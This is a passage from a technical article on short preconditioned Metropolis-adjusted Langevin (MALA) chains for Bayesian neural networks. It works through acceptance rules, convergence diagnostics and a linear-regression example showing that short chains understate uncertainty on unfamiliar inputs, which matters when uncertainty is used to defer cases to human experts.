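# Short Preconditioned MALA Chains and Posterior Uncertainty in Large Neural Networks

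## What is being estimated, and how the sampler works

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) draws random samples from a complicated probability distribution. Applied to a neural network, it produces a collection of networks instead of a single trained one. Their weights differ somewhat, but each network is a plausible fit to the training data. The networks disagree on some inputs because the training data did not determine the answer, and the size of the disagreement is used to measure the model's uncertainty.

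Each step of MALA needs a pass over the whole training set, and the sampler may need a very large number of steps before its output resembles the target distribution. With a large network, most people have only enough compute for a short run. A preconditioner, which is a matrix that rescales the steps, can make each step more effective. Some systems use the disagreement among the sampled networks to decide when to call in a human, so it matters whether a short preconditioned run estimates that disagreement reliably.

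### Handing a case to a human

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested such systems on detecting glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Their dataset had 101,442 images, about 3% of which showed the disease. For the sampling-based methods, they passed each image through 10 sampled networks and took the variance of the 10 predicted probabilities. If the variance exceeded a threshold, the image went to a human expert.

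One of the methods was a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights. Its variances were so small that neighbouring thresholds would have differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place, and Wundram and Baumgartner judged that tuning the threshold would be impractical. The network used variational inference instead of MALA, so the result is not evidence against sampling. Variational inference is an approximation that takes less computation and fits a Gaussian to the weights by optimization. The result does illustrate a hazard, because when the estimated disagreement is too small, it stays under the threshold and the system alone decides a case that a person should have seen. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) defines the critical false-negative rate to measure the resulting harm. This is the fraction of dangerous cases kept by the system that it classifies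 as safe.

If every disagreement were ten times too small, dividing the threshold by ten would send the same cases to the expert. Uneven shrinkage is worse because changing the threshold cannot correct it. A short run covers some directions in weight space much faster than others, so disagreement shrinks more for inputs whose predictions depend on the slow directions.

### Posterior, prediction and spread

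Write $\theta$ for the list of all the network's weights and $\mathcal D$ for the training data. A prior $p(\theta)$ expresses which weights seem plausible before any data arrive; a common choice is an independent Gaussian for each weight. The likelihood $p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the observed labels. Their product, up to a constant, is the posterior:

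$$\pi(\theta) = p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\ \propto\ p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta).$$

To predict the label $y^*$ of a new input $x^*$, a Bayesian averages the network's output over the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive distribution. For a real network nobody can compute the integral exactly, so one replaces it with an average over $S$ sampled sets of weights:

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,\mathcal D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta\ \approx\ \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta_s).$$

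The spread is the disagreement among the $S$ networks on one input. One measure is the variance of their predicted probabilities. Another is the mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. If two sampled networks both give a 50% chance of glaucoma, the average is 50% and the mutual information is zero. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, but the mutual information is about 0.92 bits, close to its maximum of 1.

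These situations call for different responses, but the averaged prediction alone cannot distinguish them. *JUCAL* (2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the process that generated the data, such as label noise or overlapping classes. More examples of the same kind do not reduce it, though measuring an additional feature might. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about that process, and it should shrink as training data accumulate. The spread estimates the epistemic part. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in this division and proposes a replacement, but the disagreement among sampled networks is well defined whether or not one accepts the division.

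The posterior also has a limit that no sampler can remove. It covers uncertainty about which weights are right, given the architecture and the prior. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) point out in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that it leaves out the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

### One step of MALA

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. MALA builds a chain of weight settings whose long-run distribution is the posterior. The preconditioned form below follows *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues, 2024). Here $h$ is the squared step size and $M$ is the preconditioner.

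Let $g(\theta)=\nabla\log\pi(\theta)$ be the gradient of the log posterior. From the current weights $\theta$, the sampler draws a vector $\xi$ of independent standard Gaussian numbers and proposes

$$\theta' = \theta+\tfrac h2\,M\,g(\theta)+\sqrt h\,M^{1/2}\xi .$$

The gradient term moves the weights uphill, towards higher posterior density, and the noise term scatters them. The proposal is therefore Gaussian, with mean $\theta+\frac h2 M g(\theta)$ and covariance $hM$. Its log density is

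$$\log q(\theta'\mid\theta)=-\frac1{2h}\Big(\theta'-\theta-\tfrac h2Mg(\theta)\Big)^{\!\top}M^{-1}\Big(\theta'-\theta-\tfrac h2Mg(\theta)\Big)+c .$$

The sampler also needs the density of the reverse move, from $\theta'$ back to $\theta$. Swapping the roles of the two points gives

$$\log q(\theta\mid\theta')=-\frac1{2h}\Big(\theta-\theta'-\tfrac h2Mg(\theta')\Big)^{\!\top}M^{-1}\Big(\theta-\theta'-\tfrac h2Mg(\theta')\Big)+c .$$

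The constant $c$ is the same in both lines as long as $M$ is fixed. The sampler then accepts the proposal with probability

$$\alpha(\theta,\theta')=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(\theta')\,q(\theta\mid\theta')}{\pi(\theta)\,q(\theta'\mid\theta)}\right).$$

If the sampler rejects the proposal, the chain stays at $\theta$, and $\theta$ counts once more as a sample. The unknown constant in the posterior cancels in the acceptance ratio, so the method needs only the likelihood and the prior.

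For example, suppose a single weight has a standard Gaussian posterior, with $\theta=1$, $h=0.5$, $M=1$ and a noise draw of $\xi=1$. The gradient of the log posterior is $-1$, so the proposal is $1-0.25+0.707=1.457$. The posterior density there is 0.57 times the density at 1. But the reverse move, from 1.457 to 1, is about 1.63 times as probable as the forward move because it follows the gradient. The sampler accepts the proposal with probability equal to the product of these two ratios, 0.93.

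Some algebra shows what the test measures. The logarithm of the ratio equals

$$\Big[\log\pi(\theta')-\log\pi(\theta)-\tfrac12(\theta'-\theta)^{\top}\big(g(\theta)+g(\theta')\big)\Big]+\tfrac h8\Big[g(\theta)^{\top}Mg(\theta)-g(\theta')^{\top}Mg(\theta')\Big].$$

The first bracket is the difference between the true change in log posterior and the change predicted from the gradients at the two ends of the step. It is zero when the log posterior is exactly quadratic and grows as the curvature varies more along the step. The second bracket lowers acceptance when the log posterior is steeper at the end of the step than at the start.

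The reason the posterior survives this procedure unchanged is a balance of flows. Suppose the chain's state already has distribution $\pi$. The rate at which it moves from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ is the density at $\theta$, times the density of proposing $\theta'$, times the chance of acceptance:

$$\pi(\theta)\,q(\theta'\mid\theta)\,\alpha(\theta,\theta')=\min\big(\pi(\theta)q(\theta'\mid\theta),\ \pi(\theta')q(\theta\mid\theta')\big).$$

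The right-hand side is symmetric in $\theta$ and $\theta'$, so the probability flow from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ equals the flow back. Rejected proposals leave the chain where it is. Every region of weight space therefore gains as much probability as it loses, and the next state also has distribution $\pi$. This argument holds for any step size. It shows that a chain already distributed as the posterior stays that way, but it doesn't show how fast a chain that starts elsewhere will get there.

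### What the step size, the preconditioner and the data cost

A larger step size $h$ proposes moves that go farther but are rejected more often. Fearnhead and colleagues illustrate this with random walk Metropolis, a simpler sampler that has the noise term and the accept-reject test but no gradient. On a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 1, proposals of scale 0.2, 2 and 20 had acceptance rates of 88%, 49% and 6%. The chain with scale 2 explored best, because steps at scale 0.2 barely moved the chain and those at scale 20 were mostly rejected. For MALA in high dimensions, the theoretically optimal acceptance rate under idealized assumptions is about 57%, and keeping that rate requires smaller steps as the number of weights grows.

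A posterior can be narrow along one combination of weights and wide along another. A single step size must then be small enough for the narrow direction, so the chain moves slowly along the wide one. A good preconditioner $M$ lengthens steps in wide directions and shortens them in narrow ones. For a posterior with one peak, the standard choice of $M$ is an approximation to the posterior covariance. *Quantifying the Effectiveness of Linear Preconditioning in Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Hird and Livingstone, 2023) studies the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the log posterior. Known upper bounds on the running time of MALA grow at least in proportion to $\kappa$, so a preconditioner that lowers $\kappa$ also lowers these bounds. Hird and Livingstone also prove that for some distributions no fixed matrix reduces $\kappa$, and that a diagonal preconditioner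 can increase it when the variables are strongly correlated.

$M$ should also stop changing before sample collection begins, because the balance argument above assumes a fixed proposal rule. Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, give the standard advice to tune the sampler during an initial phase and then freeze the settings.

The log posterior is a sum with one term per training example. The sampler can reuse the value and gradient at $\theta$ from the previous step, but it must compute both at $\theta'$ over the full dataset. One step of MALA therefore takes about as much computation as one epoch of training, even if the sampler rejects the proposal.

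Without the acceptance test, MALA becomes the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, whose long-run distribution is close to the posterior but has a bias that depends on $h$. Fearnhead and colleagues compared the two on a two-dimensional Gaussian posterior. At equal step size, the unadjusted sampler was more accurate when computation was very limited, and MALA was more accurate with moderate or large amounts of computation. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) replaces the full gradient in the unadjusted algorithm with an estimate from a random minibatch. Each step then takes far less computation, but the noisy gradient adds a further error.

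Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) instead uses more gradients for each proposal. It gives the weights a random momentum, simulates frictionless motion for several "leapfrog" steps, and then applies an acceptance test. With a single leapfrog step of size $\epsilon$, the new position is $\theta+\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}Mg(\theta)+\epsilon M p$, where the momentum $p$ is Gaussian with covariance $M^{-1}$. Setting $h=\epsilon^2$ recovers the MALA proposal exactly.

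### Telling whether a chain has run long enough

Chains rarely start from a posterior draw, because they are used when the posterior can't be sampled directly. The early states reflect the starting point, so practitioners discard them as burn-in, or warm-up. Hird and Livingstone define the mixing time as the smallest number of steps $n$ after which the distribution of the chain's state lies within a chosen distance of the target, which here is the posterior.

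Many mixing-time theorems assume a warm start, which is a starting distribution that gives no region more than a fixed multiple of its posterior probability. A trained start, which begins the chain at the weights an optimizer found, is not warm in this sense because it puts all the probability on one point, and the posterior gives any single point probability zero.

Successive states of a chain resemble each other, so $n$ of them carry less information than $n$ independent draws. The effective sample size (ESS) corrects for this:

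$$\text{ESS}=\frac{n}{1+2\sum_{k\ge1}\rho_k},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between values $k$ steps apart. In one of Fearnhead and colleagues' runs, again with random walk Metropolis, the denominator was 70, so 10,000 steps were worth about 143 independent draws. The ESS belongs to a particular quantity. A chain can have a high ESS for one prediction and a low one for another. For a Bayesian neural network, as Margossian and Gelman note, the predictions are the quantities to care about, since nobody wants to make inferences about individual weights.

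R-hat compares several chains. Let $W$ be the average variance inside each chain of $N$ draws, and let $B$ be $N$ times the variance of the chains' means. Then

$$\hat R=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W+\frac1N B}{W}} .$$

If the chains have settled on the same distribution, $\hat R$ is close to 1. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend at least four chains from diverse starting points, an $\hat R$ below 1.01, and an ESS above 400. They found that $\hat R$ can fall below the older threshold of 1.1 well before the chains converge.

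The traditional $\hat R$ has two weaknesses that matter particularly for short chains. The first is that it can miss errors in the spread of the draws. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains of 1,000 draws and gave one of them a third of the variance of the others, as if it had failed to reach the tails. The traditional $\hat R$ stayed well under 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions because it measures differences in the chains' means. Their revised version detects the problem because it also compares how widely the draws scatter. But it can't detect when every chain is too narrow by the same amount, since the chains' spreads then don't differ.

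The other weakness is that $\hat R$ can stay high for many short chains that have converged. In *Nested $\hat R$*, Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) split the variance of a chain's mean into a part that comes from the starting point and a part that remains even after convergence. The second part can keep $\hat R$ high, and only a longer chain reduces it. They therefore start each group of chains from a shared point and compare the group averages. This still depends on varied starting points across groups. If all the groups start at one trained network, the starting-point part is zero by construction, however far the chains are from the posterior.

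### Three errors in a finite run

Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, break the error of a sampled prediction into three components:

- Initialization error comes from the starting point. The chain has not yet run long enough for its distribution to match its long-run distribution.
- Discretization error comes from the step size. Finite steps give the chain a long-run distribution that differs from the posterior.
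- Monte Carlo error comes from having too few samples, even if each one is a fair draw.

The acceptance test removes the discretization error but not the other two. It can make the initialization error worse, because rejections, and the smaller steps needed to avoid them, slow the chain down. Sommer and colleagues drop the test partly for this reason. The Metropolis adjustment in MALA is therefore a guarantee about the chain's long-run distribution. A 50-step chain started from trained weights can apply the test correctly at every step and still cover only a small neighbourhood of those weights.

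For an average $\bar f$ of some quantity $f$ over the samples, the expected squared error splits as

$$\mathbb E\big(\bar f-\mathbb E_\pi f\big)^2=\big(\mathbb E\bar f-\mathbb E_\pi f\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}\bar f .$$

The squared bias comes from the initialization error and any discretization error, and the variance is the Monte Carlo error. Running more chains in parallel reduces the variance but, as Margossian and colleagues stress, not the bias. A thousand chains that all stop too early therefore give an estimate with low variance that is still biased.

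Monte Carlo error is often the smallest of the three. Margossian and Gelman fitted a model of an influenza outbreak using four chains, each with 1,000 warm-up steps. With 1,000 further steps per chain, the estimated median recovery time was 1.85 days in all five repetitions. With only 10 further steps per chain, the ESS was about 20 and the estimate ranged from 1.79 to 1.86 days, which is just as useful to a doctor. Confirming that such a small sample is good enough takes more computation than producing it, because $\hat R$ and the ESS are noisy at that size. Across the five short runs, $\hat R$ ranged from 0.95 to 1.22. A short sampling phase can therefore be adequate after a long warm-up, but in a large neural network the warm-up takes too much computation. Without it, the samples tend to be less spread out. Vehtari and colleagues note that the variance within any finite chain should underestimate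 the posterior variance, because the chain has not had time to explore the whole distribution.

### Two meanings of "trustworthy"

A spread can be trustworthy in two senses. Fidelity means that it is close to the spread the exact posterior would give, and checking this requires a reference, such as a case with a known answer or a very long run. Usefulness means that it is large on inputs where the model should not be relied on, which can be checked on unfamiliar inputs without a reference posterior.

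Sampling the posterior accurately does not guarantee useful uncertainty estimates, as a small example from D'Angelo and Henning shows. Suppose a model class contains only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input, and the data come from $g$ on a limited range. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on $g$. Its samples then agree everywhere, even far outside that range, and this is the correct Bayesian answer.

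Neural networks are much more flexible than a class of two functions, so the example alone does not show how they behave. D'Angelo and Henning also studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible. With common architectures, the uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training data, and samples from finite networks were consistent with this. The posterior's behavior far from the data depends heavily on the prior and the architecture, and even a perfect sampler would reproduce any failure to show high uncertainty there.

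Researchers usually test whether uncertainty scores are useful through out-of-distribution detection. They give the model familiar and unfamiliar inputs and compute the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. *probly* (2026) ran this test on a large ImageNet classifier and found that a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different random starts, clearly beat a single network.

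A good AUROC on this test is only indirect evidence that the right patients would be referred to the doctor. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that high uncertainty and being out of distribution are different properties, and that better estimates of epistemic uncertainty do not change this. A model may be uncertain about a blurred photograph of a familiar object, while an object of an unknown class may resemble a known one so closely that all the sampled networks agree. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information was the most reliable score for separating familiar from unfamiliar images, but that the best score for deciding which cases to hand over is one matched to the task's loss.

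A good result on either task also does not show that a sampler has found the posterior. In the glaucoma study, SWAG gave the best deferral on corrupted images, although it does not attempt exact sampling. It fits a Gaussian to the weights that an ordinary optimizer passes through near the end of training. A high log pointwise predictive density (LPPD), the average log probability that a model gives to the correct test answers, does not show this either. Fearnhead and colleagues observe that studies favouring SGLD on hard problems have mostly relied on such predictive scores, without measuring how closely the samples match the posterior.

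## A Gaussian posterior worked by hand: what a short chain misses

We can test how well a short chain captures posterior spread on Bayesian linear regression, where the true spread can be computed. The posterior is exactly Gaussian, with a single peak and a log density whose curvature is the same everywhere. Neural-network posteriors are less regular, so if a short chain underestimates the spread even here, there is reason to suspect it will do so for them too.

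### Where the wide directions come from

The model predicts a label as $y=x^\top\theta$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The prior makes each weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s_0^2$. If the rows of the matrix $X$ are the training inputs, the posterior covariance is

$$\Sigma=\Big(\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}+\frac{I}{s_0^2}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The first term is the precision (inverse variance) that comes from the data, and the second is the precision of the prior. Each eigenvector $v_i$ of $X^\top X$ is a direction in weight space. Its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the sum of the squared components of the training inputs along that direction. The posterior variance along $v_i$ is

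$$s_i^2=\frac{1}{\lambda_i/\sigma^2+1/s_0^2}.$$

The posterior variance is small in directions where the training inputs have large components, because $\lambda_i$ is large there. It is largest in directions where no training input has any component. There $\lambda_i=0$, and the posterior variance equals the prior variance, $s_0^2$.

For a new input $x^*$, the variance of the prediction across posterior samples is $\sum_i (v_i^\top x^*)^2 s_i^2$. This variance is small for a familiar input, which lies along directions with small $s_i^2$. An unfamiliar input has a component along some direction that the training data doesn't constrain, and most of the prediction's variance comes from that component.

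For example, suppose there are two features and 9,999 training examples. The first feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, the second is always 0, and the noise variance and prior variance are both 1. The posterior variance of the first weight is $1/(9{,}999+1)=0.0001$, and that of the second is 1. The spread, measured as a standard deviation, is therefore 0.01 at the familiar input $(1,0)$ and 1 at the unfamiliar input $(0,1)$.

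*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves a corresponding result for neural networks. If an input feature is zero in every training example, and a first-layer weight attached to it is independent of all other weights under the prior, then that weight's posterior is identical to its prior. The corner pixels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, meet the first condition because they are black in every image. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights drives the weights attached to these pixels to zero, the peak of the prior. A chain that starts at a trained network therefore has no initial spread in these directions and must develop all of it by moving.

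Sampling the full posterior width in these directions can reduce accuracy on corrupted data. Izmailov and colleagues report a Bayesian network that beat ordinary training by over 5 percentage points on clean photographs but reached only 44% accuracy on heavily pixelated ones, against 69% for ordinary training. The corruption activated features that had been constant or redundant in training, and the network multiplied them by weights drawn from the prior. A short chain leaves those weights near zero, so it would probably avoid much of the damage, but it would also lack the spread that should have flagged the images. Good accuracy on corrupted data is therefore weak evidence that a chain has covered the posterior.

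### The variance after k steps

Consider MALA without a preconditioner, in a single direction with posterior variance $s^2$. The gradient of the log posterior is $-\theta/s^2$ when the peak is at zero, so the proposal is

$$\theta'=\Big(1-\frac{h}{2s^2}\Big)\theta+\sqrt h\,\xi .$$

Start many independent chains at the peak and, for now, accept every proposal. Let $V_k$ be the variance across the chains after $k$ steps. The fresh noise is independent of the current state, so the variances add:

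$$V_{k+1}=\Big(1-\frac{h}{2s^2}\Big)^2V_k+h,\qquad V_0=0.$$

When $h$ is much smaller than $s^2$, the squared factor is close to $1-h/s^2$. The gap between $V_k$ and $s^2$ then shrinks by that factor at every step, which gives

$$V_k\approx s^2\big(1-e^{-kh/s^2}\big).$$

Fearnhead and colleagues describe the chain's limit for small steps as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull towards the centre. The formula is exact for that process.

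Reaching 95% of the true variance takes $kh\approx3s^2$, so the number of steps grows in proportion to $s^2$. A larger $h$ would reduce the number of steps, but the narrow directions limit how large $h$ can be. Once $h$ exceeds four times the variance of a direction, the multiplier $1-h/2s^2$ is below $-1$, and the gradient term moves the chain farther from the peak than it was before. The number of steps needed for the widest direction is therefore proportional to the ratio of the largest posterior variance to the smallest. For a Gaussian this ratio is the condition number $\kappa$, which is 10,000 in the two-feature example.

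### A thousand steps in the example

Set $h=0.0001$, equal to the narrow variance, and run for $k=1{,}000$ steps, so that $kh=0.1$.

In the familiar direction the multiplier is one half, so the starting point has almost no effect after about ten steps. The small-step formula doesn't apply here. An unadjusted sampler would settle at a variance of 0.000133, a third too large, but MALA's acceptance test corrects this to 0.0001, so the chain gives the right spread for the familiar input.

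In the unfamiliar direction the true variance is 1, and the result depends on which samples the user collects:

- The end states of many chains have variance $1-e^{-0.1}\approx0.095$, a standard deviation of 0.31.
- All the samples from all the chains, pooled, have the average of $V$ over the run, which is about 0.048. The standard deviation is 0.22.
- The samples of one chain, measured around that chain's own mean, have an expected variance of about 0.016. The standard deviation is 0.13.

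The last figure is the smallest because the chain's mean has drifted away from the peak, and measuring variance around that mean excludes the variation due to the drift. For runs much shorter than the relaxation time, the three variances are close to $kh$, $kh/2$ and $kh/6$.

These figures ignore rejections. MALA would reject about 8% of the proposals in this example because of the narrow direction, and each rejection also stops the chain from moving in the wide direction for that step. Accounting for this lowers the end-state variance from 0.095 to about 0.088.

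### Saturation, rankings and alarms

When $s^2$ is much larger than $kh$, the formula reduces to $V_k\approx kh$, so the chain's spread depends only on the length of the run and not on the true variance. The chain has moved too little for the pull towards the centre to have much effect. The table shows the results of the same 1,000 steps in directions of different widths. The last two rows would need a wider prior than the example has.

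| True standard deviation | End states of many chains | Pooled samples | One chain around its own mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Every direction much wider than $\sqrt{kh}=0.32$ gets an end-state spread of about 0.32.

The short chain still ranks the unfamiliar input as more uncertain than the familiar one. Its spread is 31 times as large instead of 100 times, and an AUROC computed on many such pairs would still be close to perfect. A threshold in absolute units is less reliable. If a system calls a human whenever the spread exceeds 0.5, the unfamiliar input triggers the call under the exact posterior. After 1,000 steps of the chain, no input of length 1 can trigger it, because $V_k$ never exceeds $kh$ in any direction.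 No single rescaling corrects both spreads, since the familiar one needs no correction and the unfamiliar one needs a factor of about 3. Tuning on familiar validation data doesn't reveal the problem, because the chain is accurate there.

A relative threshold, such as three times the typical familiar spread, would still work in this example. But rankings among the unfamiliar inputs are unreliable. For inputs with true spreads of 1 and 10, the chain gives spreads of 0.31 and 0.32, a difference too small to detect with a few dozen samples. The order can even reverse. An input of length 2 along a direction with standard deviation 0.3 has a true spread of 0.6, and an input of length 1 along a direction with standard deviation 1 has a true spread of 1. After 1,000 steps, the chain gives 0.49 for the first and 0.31 for the second.

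R-hat catches this only if the user computes it for the unfamiliar prediction. There, the variance of the chains' means is about 0.032 and the variance within each chain is about 0.016, so $\hat R$ is about 1.7, far above any accepted limit. For the familiar prediction it is close to 1, so a user who checks convergence only on ordinary test inputs would miss the problem. The nested version, with 64 chains in each group and all of them started at one trained network, is about 1.005 even for the unfamiliar prediction.

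### Why a good starting point does not rescue a single chain

If the user could start the chain from an exact posterior draw, there would be no initialization error, and the end states of many such chains would have the correct variance of 1. But the variance of one chain around its own mean would still be only 0.016, because 1,000 steps cover the same short distance along the wide direction wherever the chain starts.

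For a chain that starts from the posterior, the expected variance around its own mean equals the true variance minus the variance of the mean. The ESS measures the second part, so

$$\mathbb E\big[\text{variance within the chain}\big]\approx s^2\Big(1-\frac1{\text{ESS}}\Big).$$

An ESS of 20 leaves the variance about 5% too small, which hardly matters. But in the wide direction, successive states have a correlation of 0.99995, so one effective draw takes about 40,000 steps and an ESS of 20 takes about 800,000. Running twenty separate chains of 30,000 steps each and keeping only their end states takes a similar amount of total computation, and the chains can run in parallel.

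A preconditioner changes how quickly the chain's variance grows in each direction. If its entry in a given direction is $m$, the variance formula becomes $s^2(1-e^{-khm/s^2})$. Choosing $m=s^2$ makes the exponent the same everywhere, so every direction reaches the same fraction of its posterior variance after the same number of steps. This choice requires knowing the posterior covariance. A practical preconditioner uses an approximation, and it reduces the shortfall only to the extent that the approximation captures the wide directions.

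### Step size and acceptance at equilibrium

Two weights are easy to handle even when their scales differ. With millions of weights, the acceptance test further limits the step size, because it accepts or rejects the whole proposal at once and small errors in every direction add up.

Dobson, Sanz-Serna and Zygalakis (2026), in *Optimal scaling of MCMC algorithms*, explain the limit by treating each MALA proposal as one step of simulated frictionless motion. Exact motion would conserve total energy, and the sampler would accept every proposal. The finite step makes an energy error $\Delta$, and the acceptance probability is $\min(1,e^{-\Delta})$. For a target made of $d$ independent, identical parts, $\Delta$ is a sum of $d$ small errors. Each has variance proportional to $h^3$, so the total variance is proportional to $dh^3$. It stays constant as $d$ grows if

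$$h=\frac{\ell^2}{d^{1/3}}$$

for some constant $\ell$. Roberts and Rosenthal first derived this rate in 1998.

The acceptance rate of 0.574 comes from the same calculation. The symmetry of the acceptance rule forces the mean of $\Delta$ to be half its variance, up to a small correction. For large $d$ the sum is nearly Gaussian, and the average acceptance rate is

$$A=2\,\Phi\big(-\tfrac12\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}\Delta}\big),$$

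where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The typical squared distance moved per step is proportional to $hA$. Larger steps raise $h$ and lower $A$, and the product peaks at $A=0.574$ whatever the shape of the parts. A user can therefore tune the step size by watching the acceptance rate, without knowing anything else about the target.

Pillai, Stuart and Thiéry (2012), in *Optimal Scaling and Diffusion Limits for the Langevin Algorithm in High Dimensions*, proved the same scaling rate and optimal acceptance probability (0.574) for a family of targets with correlated components, so the rule does not require independent components.

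Dobson and colleagues also treat parts of unequal width. If the width of the $i$-th part is $i^{-a}$, the step size $h$ must shrink like $d^{-(2a+1/3)}$. With $a=\frac12$ this is $d^{-4/3}$, a factor of $d$ smaller than for equal widths, so the chain moves slowly along the wide parts. A preconditioner matched to the widths restores $d^{-1/3}$ for any set of widths. More elaborate proposals can improve the exponent. With one that uses three gradients per step, $h$ needs to shrink only like $d^{-1/5}$, and the optimal acceptance rate is 0.704.

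All of these results assume a chain at equilibrium, whose state already follows the posterior distribution. An acceptance rate near 0.574 is weak evidence that a chain has reached equilibrium. In the two-feature example, the sampler accepts about 92% of its proposals while the unfamiliar spread is less than a third of its true value.

### Starting at the peak

A trained network lies near a peak of the posterior, but in high dimensions random draws from the posterior almost never land near a peak. Suppose the posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1 in each of $d$ directions. When $d$ is large, the squared distance of a random draw from the centre is close to $d$, so nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell of radius $\sqrt d$. For 11 million weights, that radius is about 3,317 standard deviations. The density is highest at the centre, but the region around it has too little volume to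 contain much of the probability.

MALA has trouble leaving the centre. For a Gaussian with unit variances, the logarithm of the acceptance ratio from the previous section reduces to $\frac h8(\|\theta\|^2-\|\theta'\|^2)$. On the shell, the current and proposed points have nearly the same length and the difference almost cancels. At the centre the first term is zero and the second is about $hd$, so

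$$\log\alpha\approx-\frac{h^2d}{8}.$$

With the equilibrium step size, this equals $-\ell^4d^{1/3}/8$, so the acceptance probability falls exponentially in $d^{1/3}$. The step size $h$ must shrink like $d^{-1/2}$ to keep that probability away from zero.

Christensen, Roberts and Rosenthal (2003), in *Scaling Limits for the Transient Phase of Local Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms*, derived this result and tested it on a model, with 4,096 unknowns, of where 126 pine saplings grow in a Finnish forest. With the equilibrium step size of 0.170, a chain started from a random Gaussian draw settled within about a hundred steps and accepted 54% of its proposals, but two chains started at natural values near the peak rejected every proposal. With a step size of 0.031, of order $d^{-1/2}$, all three chains converged quickly. They then accepted about 96% of proposals, so the step was too small for efficient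 sampling after convergence.

For 11 million weights, scaled so that every posterior variance is 1, their constants give these values:

| | Equilibrium step size | Step size for starting at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for $h$ | $1.65^2/d^{1/3}$ | $2/d^{1/2}$ |
| Value of $h$ | 0.012 | 0.0006 |
| Acceptance probability at the peak | about $10^{-89}$ | 0.61 |

A chain with the larger step would never move. With the smaller step, the formula of Christensen and colleagues for the average squared weight implies that the chain needs about 5,900 steps, each requiring one pass over the training set, to reach 95% of the true variance. This is the favourable case, in which every direction has the same width, either from the start or after perfect preconditioning.

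Unequal widths make the outcome far worse. Suppose that nearly all of the 11 million directions have a standard deviation of 0.01, like the familiar direction in the example, and a few have a standard deviation of 1. The narrow directions determine the step size, which is now $h=6\times10^{-8}$. After 1,000 steps from the peak, the familiar spread is about 0.0057 and the unfamiliar spread about 0.0063, a ratio of 1.1 when the true ratio is 100. With a realistic number of samples, even the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar inputs would be close to random. At this step size, the unfamiliar variance would take about 50 million steps to reach 95% of its true value.

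With an exact preconditioner, the same 1,000 steps would give spreads of 0.0057 and 0.57. Both are too small by the same factor, so the ranking is intact and a rescaled threshold would work. In this Gaussian case, the preconditioner removes the unevenness, but the chain still moves away from the peak slowly.

The slow phase also occurs for non-Gaussian targets. Christensen and colleagues proved that for a broad class of targets with independent, identical parts, the first proposal from a peak keeps a positive acceptance probability when $h$ is of order $d^{-1/2}$. Kuntz, Ottobre and Stuart (2016), in *Non-stationary phase of the MALA algorithm*, found the same contrast for certain correlated targets, where the number of steps scales as $d^{1/2}$ away from equilibrium and $d^{1/3}$ at equilibrium. They also note that for some non-Gaussian targets the right scaling away from equilibrium depends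 on the target's shape, so the exact exponent for a neural network is uncertain.

One remedy is to begin with small steps and enlarge them later. Christensen and colleagues suggest alternating between small and large steps instead, because automatic adjustment throughout the run can destroy MALA's long-run guarantee. Zhang, Altschuler and Chewi (2026), in *Algorithmic warm starts for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, recommend dropping the acceptance test at first. Without the test, no steps are rejected, so the sampler can leave the peak with large ones. The resulting bias is tolerable during warm-up, and the adjusted sampler, which applies the test, then removes it. They prove that this works for HMC under assumptions that include a single-peaked target, and show it in simulations on a 10,000-dimensional Gaussian.

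### What the mixing-time theorems require

The scaling results describe a limit as $d$ grows. Mixing-time theorems instead bound the number of steps for a given $d$ and a whole class of targets. Chewi, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal dimension dependence of the Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm*, consider targets whose negative log density has curvature between two positive constants, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, at every point and in every direction. Such targets are called smooth and strongly log-concave, and $\kappa=\beta/\alpha$. The starting distribution must be warm, and $M_0$ is the fixed multiple in that definition. MALA then comes within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target after a number of steps of order

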